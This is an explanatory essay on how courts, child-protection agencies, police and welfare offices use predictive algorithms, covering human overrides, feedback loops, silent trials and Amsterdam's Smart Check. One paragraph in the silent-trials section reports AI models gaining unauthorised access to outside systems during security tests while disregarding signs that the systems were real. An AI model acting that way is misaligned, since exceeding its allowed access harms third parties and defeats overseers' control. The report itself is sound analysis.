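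In Kentucky, the racial gap in bail decisions was almost three times as large as the recommendations alone would have produced. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied more than 130,000 of these decisions from 2011 to 2013. Within a day of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer phoned a judge, described the case and gave the defendant's risk level as low, moderate or high. The level came from a 24-point checklist in which, for example, a pending case added seven points and a prior felony conviction added one (reproduced in McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). From June 2011, a state law recommended release without money bail for everyone with fewer than 14 points, about 90% of cases, but the checklist stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

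If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Albright attributes most of this difference to variation between judges, because judges with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. A judge could therefore have treated Black and white defendants alike and still contributed to the statewide gap.

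### Why judges follow some scores and not others

Kentucky's judges already had access to each defendant's risk level, so the new law gave them little new information about who was likely to miss court or commit a crime. The recommendation still raised the rate of release without money bail by about half for defendants near the cut-off of 14 points. Albright suggests that it protected judges from blame, because they could point to the legislature's recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime. Without a recommendation, detention is safer for the judge, because nobody can find out whether a detained defendant would have behaved well.

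The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some might not have done before. Albright estimates that judges had already consulted them in about 81% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases reduces the effect near the cut-off from 7.6 to 6.2 percentage points, so new information explains only a small part of the effect. Some judges may have complied out of respect for the legislature rather than fear of blame, but court records don't show which motive applied.

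In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to keep those with low scores out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those who just qualified for the lenient recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of the lenient recommendations. Overall, the tool did not change the incarceration rate for these offenders, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

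Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so they had high risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the tool arrived, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to that of older defendants. According to the researchers' simulation, the rise would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. By departing from the recommendations, judges reduced the tool's effect to protect a value that its objective left out. Simulations in the published version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), suggest that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Whether the judges' discretion did harm therefore depends partly on how much weight youth deserves in sentencing.

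Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders had the opposite effect to what the state intended. It could only authorise longer sentences, for people with high scores, yet average sentences fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political blame for leniency, much as Albright argues for Kentucky.

Two randomised trials allow a cleaner test, because chance determined whether the judge saw the score. Both tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American tool that scores defendants on their age and criminal history. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, so a county can make the same tool stricter or more lenient. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge the assessment only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai,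 Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyses 1,891 first hearings from this trial. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second, larger trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing.

| Share of cases | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% |
| Judge required no cash bail, without seeing the tool's output | 75% | 18% |
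| Judge required no cash bail, after seeing it | 74% | 24% |

The tool recommended release at almost the same rate in both places, but the judge in Dane County was more lenient than the tool and the judges in Utah were far harsher. A designer who knew only the tool could not have predicted whether it would make decisions more lenient or harsher. In Utah it raised the rate of release without cash bail by about five percentage points, but judges still required cash bail in most of the cases where it recommended release.

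In Dane County, the tool changed some individual decisions without changing the overall rate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen them and 75% when the judge had. But the judge made errors equally often with and without the tool. An error meant demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well anyway, or releasing someone who then missed court or committed a crime. Following the tool in every case would have produced more errors, mainly through unnecessary demands for cash.

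*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion about judges in another American city. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, which let the researchers compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. If a judge released 70%, for example, the algorithm would release the 70% with the lowest scores. At equal release rates, 90% of judges had more missed hearings and new arrests than the algorithm. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better to choose at random which recommendations to override.

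The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups used the algorithm's inputs similarly but differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges placed more importance on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker ones placed more on demographic factors such as race.

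These results are consistent with those from Dane County because the studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which isolates skill at telling risky defendants from safe ones. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. Most defendants there neither missed court nor faced a new charge, so a stricter policy was bound to require cash bail unnecessarily more often. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge does and still lead to worse decisions if officials set its threshold badly.

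Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They found that judges often override the scores, and they saw no sign that judges rely on them too heavily. The effect in Kentucky was larger, perhaps because state law backed the recommendation there.

### Overrides in child protection

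Staff discretion has worked better in child protection. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline staff who used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, whose target variables are open to dispute. The tool sometimes showed incorrect scores, and staff were less likely to follow these than correct ones, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

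They could do this because they had another source of information. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that the tool had miscalculated inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, but staff could still look up the correct records. If the county had automated the decision, or shown staff only the score, nobody could have noticed the errors. The study does not prove that staff recognised each error. They may simply have trusted the case file when it conflicted with the score, which would have protected families just as well.

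Newer trials have found benefits for children. Grimon and Mills, in *Better Together?*, randomly gave workers access to an algorithm in a trial with 4,681 observations. Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%. Workers paid closer attention to other information that the algorithm had highlighted instead of deferring to its score, and they directed investigations towards children in greater danger, whatever their predicted risk. Simulations of the algorithm acting alone did worse than workers using the algorithm.

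*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. Supervisors with the score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. Hospital admissions are a stronger measure than later reports, because a report depends on someone choosing to call. Children moved to foster homes may also have fewer reports for reasons other than safety.

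Liu and colleagues report that employment caseworkers in Switzerland largely ignored the recommendations of a tool that was, in one respect, better designed than any of these scores. The tool predicted treatment effects instead of risk. It estimated how much each training or job programme would help a particular unemployed person and recommended the best one. Behncke and others randomly assigned caseworkers access to the tool in a pilot study published in 2009, but the trial could not show whether the recommendations were good because caseworkers so rarely followed them.

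Whether discretion repairs an algorithm or defeats it seems to depend on what staff know and what they want. Allegheny's screeners had correct records that the tool lacked, and they wanted to find children in danger, which was also the tool's purpose. Virginia's judges had a goal that the tool did not account for. Extra information helps only people who can tell which parts of it matter, and most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study could not. The effort needed to override a score appears to matter less. Kentucky judges could override a recommendation with a couple of words, yet the recommendations had a large effect. Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a score, but they still departed from bad ones.

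### Patients who consult a chatbot

An algorithm's user may also be a member of the public with no training. Bean and colleagues, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each participant either to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other source, such as a search engine.

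| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |
| Control group | At least as good as people using the models | About the same as people using the models |

The models had the medical knowledge, but little of it reached the participants' answers. People often described their symptoms incompletely, and they did not always adopt the model's correct suggestions. A developer who tested only the models would have expected them to help. Tests with simulated patients did not reveal the problem either, which is a reason for caution about the simulated stakeholders in Drossman and colleagues' scheduling experiment.

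All three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. But better medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap, because the older models already identified the conditions almost every time. A newer model might do better by asking for the missing symptoms and making its advice harder to misread, but only a trial with real users can show whether it does.

### Predictions that change what they predict

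Even if everyone uses a prediction as intended, their actions can change the outcome. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when drivers avoid a road because an app has forecast a traffic jam there.

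Let θ be the settings of a model, and let D(θ) be the data that the world produces once an institution uses that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same whatever θ is. Let L(θ, D) be the model's average error on data D. A model s is *stable* if

L(s, D(s)) ≤ L(θ, D(s)) for every θ.

A model is stable if no other model would fit the data better while the institution is using it. If a bank retrains a stable model on the data that the model has helped to produce, the bank gets the same model back.

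An example from the paper, applied here to loans, shows how a bank might reach such a point. Borrowers are of two types, with x = 1 for the riskier type and x = −1 for the safer one. The model predicts a default probability of 0.5 + θx. The true probability is

0.5 + 0.1x + 0.2θx,

where the last term is the effect of the interest rate that the bank sets in response to the prediction. Before the bank used any model, 60% of the riskier borrowers defaulted, so it starts with θ = 0.1. It then retrains the model on each new set of results.

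| Model | Predicted defaults, riskier type | Actual defaults, riskier type |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old records | 60% | 62% |
| Retrained once | 62% | 62.4% |
| Retrained twice | 62.4% | 62.48% |
| Stable point | 62.5% | 62.5% |

At the stable point, the predictions match the results perfectly, so the bank has no statistical reason to suspect a problem. Yet its interest rates have raised the default rate among riskier borrowers from 60% to 62.5%, while the rate among safer borrowers has fallen from 40% to 37.5%.

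The model with the smallest error on the data it produces, which Perdomo and colleagues call *performatively optimal*, differs from the stable model. In this example it has θ = 0.1 / (1 − 2 × 0.2), or about 0.167. It predicts that 66.7% of the riskier borrowers will default, and about 63.3% do. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.233 instead of 0.234), because it pushes default rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. A bank that pursued accuracy alone would therefore cause more defaults among its riskier borrowers than one that used the stable model.

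Retraining settled quickly here because the model had only a weak influence on borrowers. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a stable point if a small change in the model causes only a sufficiently small change in the data, and if the error measure is smooth and *strongly convex* (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A later review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes extensions to settings such as those with several competing models or with users who lose trust in a model after it makes mistakes. These extensions also require limits on how strongly the data respond.

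When a model strongly influences the outcome it predicts, a single stable model may not exist, or may be too hard to compute, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). That paper looks for stability in a mixture of models instead. But Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of a product, a suitably restrained form of retraining converges towards the direction of that part, however strong the model's influence is. To rely on this result, an institution would have to know that its outcome has such a part.

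The 2020 theory also covers people who change their own data to get a better result, as some San Francisco parents tried to do with their school lists. But it assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data both times, which is doubtful when people learn. Applicants may need a year or two to work out what raises a new score.

### Patrols and the crime they find

Police software that predicts where crime will happen can create a feedback loop. Officers go where the records show the most crime, find crime there and add it to the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied the loop with an urn model, in which each ball stands for a recorded crime and its colour for the district. Every day an officer draws a ball at random and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that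 colour.

In a hypothetical example, an officer has a 20% chance of finding a crime on any visit to either of two districts, North and South. By chance, the records start with six crimes in North and four in South. Over the next 100 days, the officer will on average visit North 60 times and find 12 crimes, and visit South 40 times and find eight. The records will then show 18 crimes in North and 12 in South, so North will still have 60% of the total. An analyst who checks the prediction against the new data will find that they match exactly.

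The same would be true if the records had started at 70% or 90%. Any split between the districts tends to confirm itself, so each split is stable in roughly the sense that Perdomo and colleagues define. But early chance events shift the split before it settles. In the urn model, North's final share of the patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution, whose shape is determined by the starting counts of six and four. There is about a 27% chance that North's final share will exceed 70%, and about a 25% chance that South will end up with most of the patrols. More data will not correct the error, because the officer's visits determine what the data contain.

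If crime rates differ even slightly between two districts, the model will send every patrol to the one with the higher rate, but only in the very long run. Suppose patrols have a 10% chance of finding crime in one district and 11% in the other. Whenever the first district's records grow by 1%, the second's grow by about 1.1%. If both start with ten records, the second will on average have ten times as many only when the first has about 100 billion. A department would face the problem much sooner if its software deletes old crime records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with a 1% chance each day that any given record would be deleted. Within 1,000 days the model was sending every patrol to one district, although that district's share of the estimated drug use justified only 56.7% of them.

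Crimes that residents report enter the records regardless of where officers patrol, which weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it. Suppose two districts have crime rates of 20% and 10%, and the software gives equal weight to crimes that residents report and crimes that officers discover. In proportion to its crime, the first district should get 67% of patrols, but its share settles at 73%.

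The proposed correction discards some of the crimes that officers discover, with a larger share discarded where patrols are more frequent. If North gets 60% of patrols and South gets 40%, the department discards each crime discovered in North with a probability of 60% and each one discovered in South with a probability of 40%. On average, 4.8 of the 12 crimes found in North remain, as do 4.8 of the eight found in South. The data then correctly show the two districts as equally dangerous. The department does not need to discard any crimes that residents report. It can apply the method without access to the vendor's code, because the method changes only the software's input data.

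Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on a version of PredPol, a commercial system that police in Los Angeles and other cities have used. Without the correction, the predictions varied widely between simulations and did not settle at the right ratio. The corrected predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio. The simulations show how the loop can arise, but they do not measure how strongly it has affected any real police force.

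The correction also assumes that officers are equally likely to detect a given crime in either district, and that residents are equally likely to report one. If officers stop and search more people per visit in South, they will record more crime there, and thinning the records by patrol frequency will not remove that bias. The paper acknowledges that the correction may fail because crime reporting varies by area and by type of crime.

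The urn model also assumes that patrols have no effect on crime, so it can estimate where crime happens but not where an officer would prevent the most crime. It is designed to give each district a share of patrols equal to its share of crime, which would be a poor use of officers if patrols cannot deter the crimes in the busier district.

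## How can a false assumption be found before it does harm?

Somebody has to look for false assumptions deliberately, preferably before launch, because comparing predictions with new data will not expose an error like the one in the urn model of policing. The people who build an algorithm are well placed to do this but rarely have an organised method.

### What practitioners do with assumptions

Mothilal and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work on machine learning, for about an hour each. Thirteen were engineers or data scientists, five were managers, and the rest included designers and ethicists. The researchers chose them from 52 volunteers for their experience, and some already worked on responsible machine learning, so the participants were probably more alert to assumptions than most of their colleagues. Only one worked in government. The study can therefore describe habits, but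 it can't show how common they are in public agencies.

Some participants saw assumptions as givens outside their work. One developer's most basic assumption was that numbers can model human behaviour. The project depends on this assumption, so nobody working on it has much reason to test it. Teams often turn such givens into requirements or list them as limitations, and then stop examining them. Other participants saw assumptions as part of a particular task, such as treating an empty field in the data as truly empty. These assumptions are easier to check because their purpose is clear, but one scientist said the team lacked the time to check everything.

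Most participants looked for a false assumption only after something surprised them. A technical lead described building a model first and investigating only if the results were unexpectedly good, which can mean that the inputs contain information nobody would have when making a real prediction. Waiting for a surprise is unreliable because a false assumption can produce the results a team hopes for. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of needs was about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so nobody had reason to worry about its accuracy.

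Written records were poor too. Participants noted assumptions in change logs or mentioned them in meetings, and seldom updated the notes after acting on them. One participant wrote each assumption as a short statement and later forgot what the statements meant. A few teams kept dedicated trackers, but these mostly held a brief description and the name of the person who had to deal with the problem, with little on why the assumption was necessary. Formal paperwork did not always help. A designer who worked with state organisations described a risk questionnaire that would let a team propose a terrible system as long as the team also wrote a plan to control the risks.

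### Writing an assumption as part of an argument

Mothilal and colleagues propose that teams write down the goal first and then each assumption as a premise that supports it. A premise can concern what the goal means, why the chosen action is better than the alternatives, or how the action will achieve the goal. In their example, the developers of PaLM 2, a language model, reported in its documentation that they did not prioritise any group when they recruited people to label data. If the goal was inclusive recruitment, one hidden premise is that the world already represents every group equally, which few people would accept once they saw it written down.

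The same method works for the bus company that allows 20 seconds at every stop. Its goal is to get hospital staff to work in time for the early shift.

| What the premise concerns | Premise | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the goal | Staff are on time if the bus arrives ten minutes before the shift | Walk from the stop to the furthest ward |
| The choice of action | One boarding time for all stops is better than a separate time for each | Compute both timetables and compare them |
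| The link from action to goal | With 20 seconds at each stop, buses will arrive when the timetable says | Time the boarding at the busiest stops |

The last column was added because the proposal explains how to state a premise but not how to test it. The proposal also helps only with assumptions that somebody has already noticed, and the researchers have not tested whether teams that use it find more errors.

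### Checks on paper

One way to find overlooked assumptions is to draw a *programme logic diagram*, which connects an organisation's resources to its activities and then to short-term and long-term outcomes. Liu and colleagues borrow it from the evaluation of social programmes. For a dropout warning system, the chain might run from school records to a risk score, then to a meeting with a counsellor, tutoring, better marks and graduation. Every arrow is an assumption. If the school has no tutors, the diagram makes it easy to see which step will fail. The diagram also includes the staff time and money that the model uses, so officials can ask whether those resources would do more good elsewhere. But it does not show the size of each effect, such as whether tutoring keeps two students in a hundred from dropping out or twenty, and it leaves out any outcome that the people drawing it did not think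 of.

When the uncertain assumption is a number, the designers can rerun the program with other values. Suppose a bus route has 30 stops, 60 minutes of driving and five spare minutes at the end. Let s be the true boarding time in seconds and d the fraction by which driving takes longer than planned. The bus overruns its timetable by

0.5 · (s − 20) + 60 · d minutes,

and it starts its next run late if this is more than five. If only the boarding time is wrong, the timetable survives until s passes 30 seconds. If only the driving time is wrong, it survives until d passes about 8%. But if boarding takes 26 seconds and driving takes 4% longer, the overrun is 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 minutes, although neither error would have mattered alone. Designers therefore need to vary parameters together as well as one at a time.

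Running a program with different values for its parameters shows which ones are worth measuring. Louisville's planners, for example, could have tried both 30 and 60 seconds per stop and seen how many more buses the longer time required. This method cannot reveal an error in something that is not a parameter, such as an objective that differs from the council's goal.

Front-line staff and the people an algorithm affects can often point out that kind of error, but those who respond may not be typical. Suppose a district asks 1,000 families whether they can get to their proposed bus stop. Of the 700 with a car, 95% can, and of the 300 without one, only half can. If 40% of the families with a car reply and 10% of those without one do, 281 of the 310 replies will be positive. The district will estimate that about 94 families cannot reach their stop, when the true number is 185. Reporting the two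 groups separately would correct this, provided the carless families who reply resemble those who don't. Interviews have the same weakness. For example, the parents Robertson and colleagues interviewed in San Francisco were mostly well educated.

### Checks on new cases

*External validation* means testing a model on people and places other than those it was built on. It can expose a model that has learned the peculiarities of one hospital or county. Buyers need it because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a vendor's performance figures usually come from a different population or task, and many jurisdictions lack the data or staff to build their own model. But it can come too late. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted Epic's original sepsis model when outside researchers found how many cases it missed. External validation uses past records, so it cannot show whether live data will reach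 the model in the same form. A model built on a flawed proxy will also pass if the new records use the same proxy.

A *silent trial* runs the algorithm on live cases without letting its output affect any decision, so faults can be found before they affect anyone. In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney has a blockage. Its AUC had been 0.90 in development but was 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages, the proportion of blockages on the left and right sides, and the image format all differed from the earlier data. After they corrected for these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

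Silent trials also expose broken data connections and errors in how developers selected their past cases. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital records, gives the example of developers who exclude patients based on facts that become known only after the model would have made its prediction. The model then looks good on a group that nobody could identify at the time of prediction. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial at a British children's hospital that covered 1,052 admissions. A bus company can do something similar by driving a new timetable with empty buses, which would test the driving times and the drivers' directions but not the boarding times.

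Silent trials have no agreed standard. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI models, notes that terminology and reporting vary widely. Silent trials also raise an ethical problem, because a hidden warning may be correct and a clinician who saw it might have acted. Since staff don't see the output, a silent trial cannot show how they will respond to it.

A trial that is meant to have no consequences also rests on an assumption about its surroundings. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI company Anthropic described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic traced the false statement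 in the first three cases to a misunderstanding with the partner that had built the tests. It also faulted the models for tending to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and withdrew its first explanation, that they had simply believed what they were told. Still, the company believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both Anthropic and its partner could have tested the connection before each run without involving a model. Writing the assumption into the instructions may have made people less likely to check it.

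### Whether the institution is ready

An algorithm can pass all these checks even if the institution receiving it cannot use it. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) proposes a five-part assessment of the institution rather than the system itself, called *Institutional Alignment Readiness*.

| Part | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Who can approve the launch, and does the system fit the working day? |
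| Data | Can the institution collect representative data, and share it, at the scale required? |
| Human oversight | Are there qualified people to review the outputs and act on them? |
| Money | Who pays for maintenance and retraining after the pilot? |
| Law | Is there a legal basis for using the data, and a way for people to object? |

A team that includes technical staff, front-line workers, legal experts and an outside reviewer would answer these questions before a pilot and again before each expansion. The team would not combine the answers into a total score. Some gaps, such as doubts about whether sharing the data is legal, may rule out a launch. Others, such as too few trained operators, may only limit it to a pilot.

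The evidence comes from two projects in the Philippine education system. One estimates young children's body measurements from photographs to identify those who may need a health referral. The team had an early model within two months, but extending data collection to more schools took more than six further months because each site had to approve and coordinate it. The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Before it could expand, internal reviewers wanted a referral process, safeguards against stigmatising labels, and limits on who could see the risk scores.

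These cases show that institutional gaps can hold up a promising system. They do not test the assessment, because Legara and colleagues derived its five parts from the same two projects, neither of which had reached a broad launch. Legara and colleagues call each part independently necessary, but two unfinished projects cannot establish that. They also concede that independent teams would have to try the method in other sectors and countries before anyone could recommend it generally. For now the assessment is a sensible list of questions, and the one about having staff to act on the outputs might have helped Wisconsin's schools.

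### Checks once decisions are at stake

The first live use of an algorithm should include a comparison group, so that the institution can tell what the algorithm changed. A district could introduce a warning system in half its schools, chosen at random, and extend it a year later if students in those schools did better than the rest. *AI as an intervention* also recommends judging medical models by patients' outcomes, ideally in randomised trials, but *Transforming sepsis management* reports that prospective clinical trials support fewer than 10% of the AI medical devices approved by the American regulator.

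A staged launch is the first check that covers the whole chain, including whether staff act on the output and whether the intervention helps. Its main weakness is that it may include too few people to detect an effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dropouts from 10% to 8%, a district needs about 3,200 students in each group. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If an algorithm seriously harms one person in 1,000, a pilot with 500 people has about a 61% chance of including no such case. A small launch may also miss effects that appear only when everyone uses the algorithm, such as applicants learning what raises their score.

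Monitoring after launch can detect assumptions that become false later, such as the boarding time assumed for a stop where a clinic then opens. It works best when the institution has decided in advance what it will measure and what result would make it act. Appeals add information that the records lack, but only about errors that people notice and have the time to contest. Parents may complain about an investigation that a model wrongly selected them for, but they will probably never know if it wrongly passed them over for help.

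Little is known about how well institutions monitor their algorithms. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found few studies that observed hospitals adapting or retiring models. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit that used five years of real decisions from a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of public systems in use.

An institution may also keep using an algorithm after learning of a problem with it. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits agency has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. In May 2025 the national audit office reported serious flaws. One concern was that fraud investigators could read the advisers' notes of their conversations with parents. The agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register, according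 to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used most of these checks on a single algorithm. When a resident applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over that decision from caseworkers. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials wanted it to flag fewer people but find a larger proportion of applications with errors. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

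The city took many precautions. It chose a type of model that let staff see how it produced its results, and limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte. A person would still make every final decision. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness* also mentions training to stop staff from trusting the model too much.

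The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, heard about the plan in late 2021. Its comments led the team to remove age and other variables. But in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop altogether. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate. Testing the model for accuracy or bias could not have resolved that objection, because it was about whether the city should pursue its goal this way at all.

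The training data for Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm were a weak point from the start. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the data came from past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city also admitted that the label left room for subjective judgement.

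To test for bias, the city had to choose a definition of it. These are the figures for the first model.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

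The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of each whole group, to spread needless investigations evenly. This rules out equality on some other measures. The figures imply that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed no investigation, compared with 53% of the Dutch. If the model wrongly flags the same share of each whole group, non-Dutch applicants who need no investigation must therefore face a higher risk of being flagged than Dutch applicants who need none. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it says that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

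The city then held what amounted to a silent trial. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

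To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to the others, and it did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model also identified suitable cases 20% more accurately than caseworkers. However, Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had made the model worse for full-time parents, a group the city had not examined.

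The live pilot ran from spring to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The journalists found that the model led to more investigations rather than fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

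The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It says the final evaluation found the model apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but could not determine whether it discriminated. The site gives no figures, while Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, so the journalists' account is easier to check. Neither comparison with caseworkers is strong. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the old process, which left the city without a comparison group.

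Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the women and 8.2% of the men, a ratio of 1.22. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five. The true counts may differ, but a pilot of this size could hardly have proved that the model was fair, and the apparent reversal in bias may have been partly noise.

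A more likely explanation for the excess of investigations is that far fewer incoming applications deserved investigation than the training data implied. Suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that do not. If half of all applications deserve it, as in the training data, 30% of the flags are wrong. If only 7% do, 85% are wrong. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city had set the threshold for flagging too low and could easily have raised it. The team had falsely assumed that incoming applications would resemble past investigations, and it could have questioned this as soon as it compared the 50% and 7% rates.

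In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city council agreed with the alderman in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### A failed algorithm or a successful test?

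Smart Check was supposed to reduce investigations and avoid bias, and on the journalists' evidence it did neither. The testing was more successful. The silent trial exposed a serious bias before it could affect anyone, and the pilot stopped the city from adopting a model already described in its register entry as fairer and more effective than staff. Robodebt, by contrast, continued despite repeated rulings against its method.

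The testing could still have been stronger. After reweighting the model, the city moved to a pilot with real consequences. Another silent trial on fresh applications might have revealed the new problems without subjecting anyone to a needless investigation. A comparison group would have shown whether the model did better than caseworkers. The Participation Council had raised its objection about proportionality more than a year before the pilot, when the city would have lost less by stopping.

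Ending the pilot also returned the decision to caseworkers, who had shown bias against women and Dutch nationals in the city's own test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept, because many of the objections to the model apply to the caseworkers too. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

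## When should an institution repair an algorithm, and when should it stop using it?

Amsterdam stopped using its welfare model, while other institutions have corrected a faulty algorithm and kept it. Researchers disagree about how to choose between the two. Some would repair the model. Others would compare it with whatever it replaced, change how designers work, or refuse to base certain decisions on predictions.

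### Repair the model

The argument for repair is that many failures come from one wrong target or number, which designers can fix without changing the rest of the system. For example, giving the hospital algorithm that predicted costs a new target variable removed most of its racial gap. Universal Credit needed only a short amendment to deal with early paydays for people on monthly salaries. Abandoning either system would also have meant losing whatever it did well.

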